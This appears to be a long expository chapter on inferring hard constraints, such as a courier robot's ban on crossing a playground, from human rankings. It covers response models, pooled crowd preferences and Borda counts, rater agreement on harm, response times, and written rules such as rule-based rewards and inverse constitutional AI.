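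A program that assumes the wrong one of these two standards can badly misjudge a constraint. The gravel lane in the earlier example saves 4 minutes to the road's 2, but leads through the playground one time in ten. If the owner's penalty for that is 15 minutes, the lane is worth 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 minutes on average, so taking it is the right decision. If she judges by regret, she ranks a lane trip above a road trip even when the lane trip went through the playground. With a penalty of p minutes, a program that assumes she adds up rewards treats that ranking as evidence that 4 − p is more than 2, and infers a penalty of less than 2 minutes.

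With a ban, the mistake is different. She thinks the lane is a bad choice because it is risky, so she ranks it below the road even when the robot stayed on the gravel, and the program infers that she dislikes gravel.

Knox and colleagues tested their idea with a game in which a van makes deliveries on a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each step had a small cost. After learning the rules, people compared short clips of the van's movements. The final data contained 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model predicted these preferences with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed rewards and 0.69 for guessing. This means the typical probability given to a person's actual answer was about 57% for the regret model, 54% for summed rewards and 50% for guessing.

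That is a modest advantage, and with enough data both models led to nearly optimal driving. With small samples, the regret model did so more often. People may also be worse at judging by regret in harder tasks, because they have to recognise the best decision. We can learn little about constraints from the experiment, because the researchers removed anyone who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it, on the grounds that they had misunderstood or weren't paying attention. That check is sensible when the rules of the game are known, but an engineer who doesn't know an owner's rules can't use it.

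### How wrong can the response model be?

No response model will describe the owner exactly, so it matters whether small mistakes in the model lead to small mistakes in the result. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies this for demonstrations. It first shows that when actions vary continuously, as in steering, there is always a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose reward the program gets very wrong. The constructed person differs from the model only at the exact actions in the dataset, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

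The second result is more encouraging. If people's choices respond to the reward in a suitably regular way, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most 2/c times the error in the response model, where the constant c measures how strongly the evidence changes as the reward changes. In tests with simulated biases and with ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game, better models of the player gave more accurate inferred rewards.

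This guarantee is weak for constraints. For a choice between two routes in the Bradley–Terry model, c can be no larger than P(1 − P) at the largest lead the engineer wants to consider. The multiplier 2/c is therefore at least 10 for leads of up to 1 minute, at least 300 for leads of up to 5 minutes, and at least 44,000 for leads of up to 10 minutes.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that a wrong model of people can do harm even with less contrived biases. The researchers simulated people who were short-sighted, too optimistic or biased in other ways, and inferred their rewards from their behaviour. Assuming that these people were rational apart from random noise could give a worse result than keeping the initial guess.

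The same study found that a bias can help a program infer a person's reward if the program accounts for it. In one test, the program had to work out which of four rewards a simulated driver had by watching the driver merge into traffic. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved almost the same under all four, so the program learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead sometimes swerved off the road to overtake, but only when the reward put enough weight on speed. This gave the program about half the information it needed to identify the reward.

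A known bias could likewise reveal the size of the owner's penalty. Suppose no shortcut in town saves more than 8 minutes, and she refuses them all in the morning. During the afternoon rush, each minute feels three times as long to her, and she accepts a crossing that saves 8 minutes but refuses one that saves 6. If the engineer knows about the factor of three, he can infer that the penalty is between 18 and 24 morning minutes, which is more than any shortcut saves. He would infer a penalty of only 6 to 8 minutes if he ignored her impatience.

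The engineer may not need the exact factor. Chan and colleagues found that programs assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong amount often did much better than those assuming only random noise. If the engineer guesses that afternoon minutes feel twice as long, the estimate is between 12 and 16, which is too low but closer than an estimate of 6 to 8.

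## Rankings pooled from many people

So far, one owner has answered all the questions. Most datasets mix answers from many people, who may share a limit but agree on little else. Suppose the courier company serves dozens of shops and trains one robot on all the owners' rankings, without recording who gave which answer. Some owners want speed, and others want a quiet route for their wedding cakes. Pooling their answers can make a ban on the playground easier to detect if all the owners share it, but can hide the ban if only some of them do.

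### What a program learns from a mixed crowd

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the data, such as who answered. They prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, ranks the options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by how many others it beats, averaged over the voters.

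Suppose there are four routes. Owners who prefer speed rank the main road first, then a back lane, then the riverside path. Owners who prefer quiet rank those three in reverse order. Everyone ranks the playground shortcut last.

| Route | Both kinds of owner equally common | Ten speed-lovers to one quiet-lover |
|---|---|---|
| Main road | 2.00 | 2.82 |
| Back lane | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Riverside path | 2.00 | 1.18 |
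| Playground shortcut | 0 | 0 |

In the evenly mixed crowd, the owners' tastes cancel out, and only the effect of the ban remains in the pooled scores. This is the best case for pooling, because the engineer can find the ban without knowing anyone's reward in advance. In the lopsided crowd, the shortcut still comes last, but the scores also reflect the majority's taste for speed. The riverside path, which nobody forbids, now scores closer to the shortcut than to the main road.

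### A penalty larger than any difference in taste

Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, work out when a whole crowd will rank safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour. They split each person's reward into a personal part and a shared part. The shared part subtracts a penalty K for every unsafe step and is otherwise zero. If a trajectory has L steps and nobody's personal reward for a step is ever larger than M in either direction, the condition is

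K > 2 × L × M.

For example, suppose a route has 10 steps and each owner values each step at between −1 and 1. A safe route is then worth at least −10 to any owner, and an unsafe route is worth at most 10 − K. If K = 21, an unsafe route is worth at most −11, so every owner ranks every safe route above every unsafe one, whatever their tastes.

If everyone prefers route A to route B, a pooled model learns that order too. Anyone who ranks B above a third route must also rank A above it. A therefore ranks above each third route at least as often as B does, and it always ranks above B, so its Borda count is higher.

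The guarantee fails with a moderate penalty. If K = 15, the attractive unsafe route is worth −5, and an owner who loves it will choose it over a safe route worth −10. The ban may still hold for most pairs, because few pairs contain both the best unsafe route and the worst safe one.

Lin and Brown's own experiments depend on this leeway. They set K to 10 because larger values made it hard for the simulated robots to explore. In a task called Run, the personal reward is at most 1 per step and people compare clips of 64 steps, so the condition requires a K above 128. But a robot receives the penalty at every step it spends past a wall. Seven such steps add up to a penalty of 70, which exceeds the maximum personal reward of 64 for a clip.

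### When one group supplies most of the answers

Lin and Brown's second theorem concerns a group that dominates the data. Let T be the number of trajectories. For every two trajectories that people rank differently, count how many others the group places between them, and let N be the smallest of these counts. If the group's share of the answers exceeds

(T − 1)/(T + N),

the pooled ranking is identical to the group's own ranking. For the four routes above, T is 4 and N is 0, so the speed-lovers are certain to prevail with more than 75% of the answers. In fact any majority is enough in that example. With 1,000 trajectories and N still 0, the theorem requires more than 99.9%, so it says little about realistic data.

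The experiments show distortion at much smaller shares. In one version of each task, a single group supplied ten times as many comparisons as each of the others. In Run, this majority wanted the robot to stand still and the minority wanted it to move fast. Both wanted it to stay between two walls. The pooled model gave safe clips higher rewards than unsafe ones, as the first theorem predicts. It also gave clips that suited the majority higher rewards than equally safe clips that suited the minority.

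That matters if an engineer wants to reuse the ban for a new job. Say a florist joins the scheme and needs slow, smooth deliveries. The obvious method is to write a simple reward for the florist's job that ignores safety, then add the pooled reward with some weight. With a weight of 0.1, Lin and Brown's robots did their new tasks well but often broke the safety rule. With a weight of 0.9, they were safe but earned high rewards only on tasks similar to what the majority wanted. At that weight, the florist's robot would keep out of the playground but hurry down the main road.

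### Combining skills instead of rewards

Lin and Brown's remedy never adds the two rewards together:

1. A program looks at a set of comparisons from one person, 16 in most of the experiments, and infers what type of person gave them. This step builds on the method of Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*.
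2. The program learns a separate way of behaving, called a skill, for each type. One skill might be driving fast and another driving quietly.
3. For a new task, a controller chooses which skill to use at each step, and it tries only to maximise the new task's reward.

If every skill avoids the playground, so does any combination of them. Skills are never perfect, so Lin and Brown also bound the expected number of violations. If each skill falls short of the best possible reward by at most δ and a trip uses m stretches of skill, the bound is mδ/K. With K = 10, a shortfall of 2 and five stretches, the bound is one expected violation per trip, which is a loose guarantee for a playground.

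The table shows averages over six simulated robot tasks in which every group gave the same number of answers. Values are scaled so that a robot trained with the true safety rule has a reward of 1 and a robot trained on the new task alone has a safety cost of 1.

| Training | Reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| New task's reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| New task's reward and pooled reward, equal weights | 0.82 | 0.05 |
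| Skills, learned by way of a reward | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Skills, learned directly from comparisons | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| New task's reward plus a reward from comparisons about safety alone | 1.04 | 0.01 |

The skills removed nearly all of the violations and lowered the reward by about 7–8%. Their results changed little with the ten-to-one data, where average reward fell and average cost rose by at most 0.02 each. Adding rewards did worse with that data. Averaged over ten different weights, its reward fell from 1.07 to 0.93 and its cost rose from 0.35 to 0.45.

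The last row of the table is most useful to an engineer who can still choose what to ask. When the simulated people compared clips for safety alone, a simple pooled reward beat both versions of the skill method. The skill method is for existing data that mixes the two concerns.

It also has a weakness with soft constraints. If the limit is 10 metres of playground per trip, one skill might cut a 10-metre corner at the start and another might cut one at the end. Each respects the limit, but a controller that switches between them halfway can cross 20 metres. Lin and Brown suggest keeping to one skill for longer, which makes the robot less flexible.

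Wrong answers and fewer comparisons from each person both hurt the safety of the skills much more than their reward. If a person compares only two unsafe clips, the program may treat the less bad one as something that person wants.

A script produced all the answers from a reward that included a shared penalty. Lin and Brown say it is still an open question whether real people's answers contain such a shared structure.

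### Owners with different limits

Real owners may all dislike crossing playgrounds but tolerate different amounts of it. Lin and Brown consider this case too, and conclude that the only limit all the owners share is the most permissive one. If three owners accept up to 0, 15 and 30 metres of playground, the only routes all three reject are those that cross more than 30 metres.

The pooled ranking may fall somewhere in between. Suppose the routes cross 0, 10, 20 and 40 metres, and longer crossings save more time. Each owner ranks the routes within her limit from fastest to slowest, followed by the routes beyond it in order of how far they exceed it.

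| Owner's limit | Her ranking, by metres crossed |
|---|---|
| 0 metres | 0, 10, 20, 40 |
| 15 metres | 10, 0, 20, 40 |
| 30 metres | 20, 10, 0, 40 |

Each route scores one point for every route it beats in each owner's ranking, which gives the 10-metre route 7 points, the road 6, the 20-metre route 5 and the 40-metre route 0. A robot trained on the pooled ranking cuts the corner on every trip, although one owner has forbidden it.

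Disagreement also shrinks the penalty a program infers, much as random slips do. Suppose 70% of owners ban crossings absolutely and 30% don't mind them at all. If a shortcut saves 4 minutes over the road, 70% refuse it. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, that refusal rate implies that the road is better by ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 minutes, so the inferred penalty is 4.85 minutes. If the shortcut saves 20 minutes, the same 70% refuse and the inferred penalty is 20.85 minutes. Neither figure matches the penalty of anyone in the town. A refusal rate that stays the same as the saving grows suggests that the crowd contains two kinds of people, or one kind that slips.

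### A limit that only a minority holds

Now suppose that 80 of 100 owners don't mind crossings and like a shortcut because it saves a minute. The other 20 have children who use the playground and would accept a 100-minute delay to prevent a crossing. The average value of the shortcut across all 100 owners is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (1 − 100) = −19 minutes, so it is much worse than the longer route. But 80% of the owners rank the shortcut higher, and a program that compares only these two routes learns that the shortcut is better.

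Siththaranjan and colleagues explain why pooled rankings don't show how strongly people object to an option. An option's Borda count is its average position across people's rankings. A parent who would give up 100 minutes to avoid the shortcut ranks it last, and one who would give up 1,000 minutes can't rank it any lower. They also prove that no method can always recover even the order of the options' average rewards from anonymous comparisons, however many there are.

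Their example is a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is US aid for low-income students. Training on the pooled rankings teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority but badly hurts the few who need the money.

Routes that nobody wants can affect whether the minority's ban disappears. Suppose the engineer adds some slow roads to the comparisons. All the owners rank them below the ordinary road, but the 20 parents rank them above the shortcut.

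| Slow roads added | Shortcut's Borda count | Ordinary road's Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

With four slow roads in the data, the robot stays out of the playground. No owner has changed her mind, but the extra options let the parents rank the shortcut below more alternatives.

The 80 owners could restore their shortcut by lying about their preferences. If they ranked the ordinary road last and put the slow roads above it in no particular order, the ordinary road's score would drop to 1.0 and the shortcut would win with 4.0. Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count gives voters an incentive to rank dishonestly, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people who rate chatbot replies have the same incentive.

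Pooling gives the right order when people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. A ban that only some people share is nearly the opposite case, because people disagree mainly about the routes through the playground.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of possible rewards for each option instead of one number, so that a wide range can indicate hidden context. They tested this on the HH-RLHF dataset, in which some people had compared chatbot replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The test used prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful replies. A standard model scored the harmful reply higher for 52.4% of these prompts when trained on the helpfulness comparisons, 3.7% when trained on the harmlessness comparisons, and 25.1% when trained on both.

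When one version of the new method scored each reply by the low end of its range, the figure fell to 13.4%, and the method lost little accuracy in judging helpfulness. That is still well above the 3.7% for the model trained only on harmlessness, but that model was no better than chance at judging which replies were helpful.

A courier that judged routes by the low end of the range would probably avoid the playground for the sake of the 20 parents. But the comparisons don't show which objections are bans, so it might also avoid the lane because a few owners find it ugly. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that deferring to whoever has the most extreme preferences can also be dangerous.

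### Majorities that go round in circles

One person's choices seldom form a genuine cycle, but a group's can, even if every member is perfectly consistent. Suppose three owners rank three permitted routes:

- The baker prefers the main road, then the lane, then the riverside path.
- The florist prefers the lane, then the riverside path, then the main road.
- The butcher prefers the riverside path, then the main road, then the lane.

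Two of the three people prefer the main road to the lane, two prefer the lane to the riverside path, and two prefer the riverside path to the main road. No reward can match all three majorities. The Bradley–Terry model would give the three routes equal rewards.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, leaving exact ties aside, some reward agrees with the majority on every pair if and only if the majority preferences contain no such cycle. With three options, about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings produce a cycle. If at least three people rank the options at random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of options grows. The same holds if some options are more popular than others, as long as the differences in popularity stay within fixed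 bounds.

That result is less worrying for constraints than it sounds, because random rankings don't reflect a firm ban. Suppose more than half of the owners rank every playground route below every other route. A cycle containing both kinds of route would require a majority to prefer some playground route to a permitted one, which is impossible here. The owners' majority preferences may still form a cycle among the permitted routes, but no cycle can include both permitted and playground routes.

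In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) model cycles by giving each chatbot reply an ordinary score and adding a second term that depends on the pair of replies being compared. They prove that an earlier model, which had only the second term, can't always represent a cycle together with an option that beats everything in it. The same must be true of an option that loses to everything in the cycle, such as a forbidden route, because reversing every preference turns one case into the other. Adding the ordinary score solves this problem.

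On a benchmark of reply quality, the combined model was right 57.6% of the time with a small language model and 71.0% with a larger one, compared with 56.4% and 70.1% for the best alternative. These gains are small, and the direct tests of cycles used artificial preferences.

A constraint expressed as a threshold needs one number per route, but the model's circular term has a value only for a pair of routes, so a threshold can't be applied to it. Huang and colleagues also restrict the ordinary score to a fixed range to keep training stable. This limits the size of any penalty the score can express, so a ban would again become a finite penalty.

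### How far raters agree about harm

Lin and Brown's theorem assumes that everyone prefers every safe trajectory to every unsafe one. Several datasets show how often people agree about harm, but none tests this exact assumption.

In *Safe RLHF*, raters agreed with one another 66.53% of the time about safety and 69.00% of the time about helpfulness. Other raters, who gave one overall judgment combining the two, agreed only 61.65% of the time. Asking about safety and helpfulness separately therefore increased agreement. But raters agreed slightly less about safety than about helpfulness, which is the opposite of what we'd expect if safety were the one thing they all shared.

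*Athena* (2024) found a much larger difference in the expected direction. Three people judged how safely and how helpfully an AI agent had carried out its tasks. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.76 for safety and 0.44 for helpfulness. (Kappa is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.) *Athena* attributes the low agreement on helpfulness to different ideas of what "helpful" means. The raters judged whole courses of action, so this study is closer to the courier's case than ratings of chatbot replies are.

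People agree less about harm in borderline cases. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) collected labels for prompts that an automatic safety filter had misjudged, and reports a kappa of 0.55 on whether a prompt was harmful or safe. On the full four-point scale, raters who disagreed were usually one step apart. One would expect this if raters shared a sense of harm but drew the line in slightly different places.

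Similar totals can hide such disagreements. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) describes a second round of labelling for 400 items from the HH-RLHF data. The two rounds classed 162 and 170 of them as harmful, but often gave the same item different labels. The kappa across all the labels was only 0.50.

The *Safe RLHF* figure is also hard to apply to the theorem, because raters can share a ban and still disagree about which of two harmless replies is safer or which of two dangerous replies is worse. The theorem fails only if someone prefers the unsafe reply when the other is safe. An engineer could measure this directly by counting disagreements on pairs where nearly everyone labels one reply safe and the other unsafe.

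High agreement can also come from training. The company that labelled the data for *BeaverTails* (2023) checked samples of its workers' answers, and the agreement rate in these checks rose from 60–70% to 88–92% over two months. The workers had presumably learned to apply the project's definition of harm. A constraint inferred from their answers would then be the one in the instructions, not necessarily one the workers would set themselves.

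## Asking questions that reveal constraints better

The methods so far mostly accept people's answers and correct for errors afterwards. An engineer can also change the questions or record more than the choice itself.

### Teaching people to answer as the program assumes

A program that assumes people rank outcomes by total reward will misinterpret an owner who ranks by the quality of the decisions, since she may prefer a sensible choice that turned out badly. The usual remedy is to model people's responses more accurately. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, instead tried to get people to respond in the way the model assumes.

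Their participants learned the van game that Knox and colleagues had used to study regret, then compared pairs of short clips. The researchers wanted some people to pick the clip that had earned more points so far, and others to pick the clip with less regret, that is, with better decisions. They tried three methods:

- **Showing the figures.** The screen displayed each clip's points to 39 people and its regret to 43, without telling them to use it. Another 42 saw neither.
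- **Training.** Ten people learned to work out the points and ten the regret. They practised with feedback, then answered on their own, as did ten people without this training. In a follow-up, new groups trained on the van game but answered questions about a spaceship game with different rewards.
- **Rewording the question.** Three groups of nine people answered "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

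The table shows how many answers matched each rule, first without the change and then with it.

| Method | Points | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the figures | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, same game | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, different game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Showing the figures worked well, but it requires knowing the reward, which is what the engineer wants to find out. People who received training took about twice as long to finish as those who didn't. Training in regret also failed to carry over to the spaceship game. The researchers suspect fatigue, because those participants found it harder to concentrate than the ones who had learned to count points. Rewording the question takes almost no effort, but it only shifted people towards points.

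The program didn't always perform better when people's answers agreed more closely with a rule. In the van game, it drove well less often when it learned from people trained to count points than when it learned from the untrained group. The researchers attribute this to gaps in what point totals can identify.

If researchers teach people how to answer, the answers may simply reflect the teaching. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they want to change only how people express their reward, and that no way of asking is neutral. They cite studies in which people changed their answers once they believed an AI system would learn from them, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it a norm.

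Their experiments can't show whether training changes people's values, because the researchers supplied the values. The trainees' opinions are some reason for concern. When asked to rate from 1 to 7 how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, people trained to judge by regret averaged 6.3, but those trained to count points averaged only 4.2.

The worry is more serious for constraints. Both rules treat a dead sheep as a loss of 50 points. If an engineer taught the courier's owner to add up minutes and metres the same way, she would learn to trade them off, and her ban would become a penalty. The study doesn't test this because, like the earlier van study, it excluded anyone who preferred hitting a sheep.

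It would be safer to teach the courier's owner only what she is supposed to judge, and let her decide how much the playground matters. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest asking about outcomes and decisions separately. Winning a lottery is better than losing it, for example, but buying the ticket may still be a bad decision. If the owner says that taking the gravel lane was a worse decision than taking the road, her penalty is above 20 minutes. She could never show this by comparing finished trips that differ by only 2 minutes.

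### Asking for the reason

When the owner rejects a sandy playground, her choice doesn't show whether she is protecting the children or the robot's wheels, so the engineer could ask her.

*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) did this for a simulated racing car that should stay off the grass. The program first learned to imitate the game from 600 recorded drives. A person then drove in the imitation for about five minutes, sometimes going onto the grass on purpose, and the program cut these drives into short clips.

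For each pair of clips, the person said whether the first was safe and whether the second was safe. Only if both were safe did the person choose between them, usually for the one that had driven further. The program turned the answers into targets for a Bradley–Terry model:

- If only one clip was safe, it should win with probability 1.
- If both were safe, the preferred clip should win with probability 0.75.
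- If both were unsafe, or the person had no preference, each should win with probability 0.5.

A target of 0.75 fits best when the preferred clip leads by ln 3, or about 1.1. A target of 1 has no best lead, because a larger one always fits better. In effect, the method applies label smoothing to everything except safety, so ordinary preferences push two clips only a limited distance apart, while safety preferences can push them much further.

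Asking for reasons added little time. A question with a reason took 7.9 seconds on average, compared with 7.1 for a plain preference, so 500 questions took 66 minutes instead of 59. In ten test drives, the car trained with reasons spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on preferences alone. It slowed down for bends, and it covered less of the track than a car trained on preferences that allowed ties.

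Errors about performance harmed the method less than errors about safety. Changing 60% of the answers to pairs in which both clips were safe did limited damage. The car still largely avoided the grass when 10% of the answers about safety were wrong, but no longer did so above 15%.

A second person went through the same 600 questions. When both people gave an answer, they disagreed on about 2% of the pairs with an unsafe clip and 23% of the pairs without one. This supports the idea that constraints produce clear-cut comparisons, although both people skipped 172 questions, some because the case was debatable.

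The test used real people and a real safety limit, but only two people took part, and the researchers had chosen the limit. The first two questions also only collect safety labels, so the improvement may have little to do with people giving reasons. Because two unsafe clips count as a tie, the program doesn't learn that driving deep into the grass is worse than touching the edge.

A harder version of the game added potholes and other cars, and the person named the most serious problem in each pair. The researchers could then set a separate target for each kind of problem. Lowering the targets for potholes and cars from 1 to 0.98 nearly eliminated driving on the grass, but the car hit more potholes and other cars. The limits also affected one another, because when the target for collisions was low, other cars knocked the car into potholes it would otherwise have avoided.

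For the courier, the owner's reasons would let the engineer separate the effect of sand from the effect of children on the owner's rankings, without finding a playground that has no sand. These reasons are not fully reliable, since many people in Wu's experiment defended choices they hadn't made, so the engineer should still check a few of them against new routes.

### Timing the answer

When the owner always chooses the road, her choices say almost nothing about how much she prefers it. How fast she chooses might.

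Even a clear majority of choices can mislead. Suppose she picks the road 60 times out of 100. If she slightly prefers it on those occasions, but strongly prefers the shortcut on the other 40, the shortcut could be better on average. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, show that response times can rule this out. They assume only that people decide faster when the difference between the options is larger. If the road is chosen with probability p, the test is whether, for every time t,

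F(shortcut, t) ≤ (p/(1 − p)) × F(road, t),

where F is the share of an option's choices that she makes within t seconds. In terms of counts, the road must be ahead at every moment. If she has chosen the road 10 times and the shortcut 20 times within two seconds, her 60% majority for the road doesn't prove that she prefers it. If the road is ahead from the start, it does, whatever the shape of her errors.

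Most machine-learning work on response times goes further and assumes a *drift-diffusion model*, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it favours one option strongly enough. The evidence builds up faster when the options differ more in value. The resulting choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, and the model also predicts the average thinking time. The table assumes β = 1 and an owner who thinks for 10 seconds when two routes are equally good.

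| Lead of the road | Chance that she chooses it | Average thinking time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 50% | 10.0 seconds |
| 1 minute | 73% | 9.2 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 99.3% | 3.9 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 99.995% | 2.0 seconds |
| 20 minutes | almost 100% | 1.0 second |

Counting choices can't practically distinguish a lead of 10 from a lead of 20, but the thinking times differ by a factor of two. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves that the error in an estimated reward grows exponentially with the size of the true reward when a program uses only choices, and much more slowly when it also uses response times. In *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024), response times also helped most when preferences were strong. That study took its settings from three datasets of real choices and response times, but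 it simulated the answers, so they followed the model by design.

Real owners also need time to read the map, which the engineer has to subtract to find the thinking time. If the engineer overestimates the reading time by one second, a lead of 10 minutes looks like 20. If the engineer underestimates it by one second, the same lead looks like 6.7 minutes. A ban would mean no thinking time, only one second less than for a penalty that gives the road a lead of 20 minutes.

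Response times could also help when a group contains people whose preferences differ. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a program can't always adapt to a new person's reward from choices alone, but can if it also has response times. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses response times to recover a group's average preference without knowing who gave which answer. For example, the 20 parents who object strongly to the shortcut should answer much faster than the 80 owners who like it slightly.

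In the best test with real annotators, response times were not a useful sign of how strongly people preferred one chatbot reply to another. That test, in *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025), used comparisons from 227 crowdworkers. The method treats a person's faster answers as stronger preferences and uses only the order of the times, so it doesn't matter that some people are slower than others. It did work on simulated data.

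Agreement between the four people who judged each pair was more useful, raising the score on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points. Asking people whether their preference was slight or clear raised it by only 0.6 points, which could be chance. This is discouraging for methods such as PBICRL that rely on people to say how far apart two groups are.

Kaufmann and colleagues think the response times may have failed because the workers also had to record reasons and strengths, which made every answer slower. If so, an engineer who wants both reasons and times should record the time before asking for the reason. All of these studies concern general preferences, and none tests whether people reject a forbidden option faster than one they merely dislike.

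### Raising the temptation

The engineer can measure a refusal more directly by offering larger and larger savings, up to the largest the robot will ever encounter. If that is 45 minutes, as before, the engineer asks the owner about shortcuts across the playground that save 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 45 minutes over the road. The engineer asks about each saving three times, on different maps and among unrelated questions, and uses the majority answer.

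The repeats guard against slips. If 5% of her answers are slips and she answers each question once, there is a 26% chance that at least one of the six answers is wrong. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer lowers that chance to about 4% and requires 18 questions in total.

The table shows how many times out of three some owners might refuse.

| Owner | 2 min | 4 min | 8 min | 16 min | 32 min | 45 min |
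|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 12 minutes | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ban, with one slip | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| No settled limit, small savings first | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No settled limit, large savings first | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The first owner gives way at a saving of between 8 and 16 minutes. Narrowing this range takes more questions because her answers vary near her limit. At a saving of 11 minutes she refuses 73% of the time, so the majority of three answers is right only 82% of the time.

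The second owner crosses once to save 4 minutes, then refuses to cross to save 8, 16, 32 or 45. Someone trading minutes against crossings would also cross for the larger savings, so the one crossing was probably a mistake. Since she refuses even the largest saving, the robot can treat her limit as a ban.

The last two rows describe one owner on two occasions, and her limit depends on where the questions started. An engineer who only raised the offer would have recorded a penalty of 4 to 8 minutes and missed this dependence. The engineer can detect it by asking about the savings in both increasing and decreasing order, with some time in between. Someone who gives in only at the end of a long session may just be tired, so the engineer should repeat that question on another day.

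Saving time is only one reason an owner might lift a ban. She might refuse to save 45 minutes when the parcel contains socks but agree to save 5 when it contains medicine. Her ban has an exception, which the engineer will find only by varying the parcel, the time of day and whether anyone is in the playground.

Researchers have tried parts of this procedure on people. The factory study usually offered the largest saving first, and Baron and Leshner varied the chances of harm and benefit. Neither study combined rising offers with repeated questions and a change of order. That combination would be needed to tell a ban from a slip or from a limit that the questions created.

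Questions near a person's limit can also take longer to answer. In an idealised simulation, *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* found that asking about nearly equal options improved what a program learned from choices, but the program already knew which options were nearly equal. In the simulations based on real datasets, it had to guess, the simulated people took longer over close decisions, and the same strategy did worse than spreading the questions more evenly. The courier's engineer at least knows whether to raise or lower the saving to get closer to the courier's limit, since a larger saving always makes the shortcut more attractive.

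### Writing the limit down

The owner could say, "Never drive through the playground." No finite set of refusals can establish a rule without exceptions, although people do break limits they have stated. Companies that train language models also write down some of their limits.

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, OpenAI's Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) argue that people's comparisons, when made without precise instructions, can make a model too cautious or judgmental in tone, and that collecting new comparisons is expensive when the desired behaviour changes. They wrote rules, such as that a refusal should not be judgmental, and had a language model check each reply against them. On a measure that combines safety and usefulness, the resulting model scored 97.1 out of 100, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human feedback.

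However, their program gave each rule a weight and added the result to the ordinary reward, so a rule that sounds absolute in English became a finite penalty in training.

In "Claude's new constitution" (January 2026), Anthropic mostly explains why its Claude models should behave in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. It says such rules can make a model's behaviour more predictable, more transparent and easier to test, but can work badly in situations nobody anticipated or when a model follows them too rigidly. The courier's owner faces the same choice when she decides whether "never" should apply on a night when a child needs medicine.

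A program can also try to write the rules itself, from people's rankings. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) call this *inverse constitutional AI*, after a training method that starts from written principles:

1. A language model reads the comparisons and suggests principles that might explain them.
2. The program merges similar principles and tests each one on the data.
3. It keeps a short list of those that predict people's choices best.
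4. A language model then answers the comparisons again using only this list, and the score is how often it matches the original answers.

The principles helped most when the model's default predictions were poor. When the researchers reversed people's preferences, a model given the extracted principles reproduced the reversed preferences far better than the same model without them. The principles helped less with ordinary preferences, because the model could already predict many of those. These tests used general preferences between chatbot replies, so they don't show whether the method can find a hard constraint.

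Putting the rankings into words also adds no information about the owner. "Never cross the playground", "cross only to save more than 8 minutes" and "avoid sand" may all fit her answers equally well. But she can read these rules, unlike the weights in a reward model, so the engineer can show her all three and ask which one she meant.
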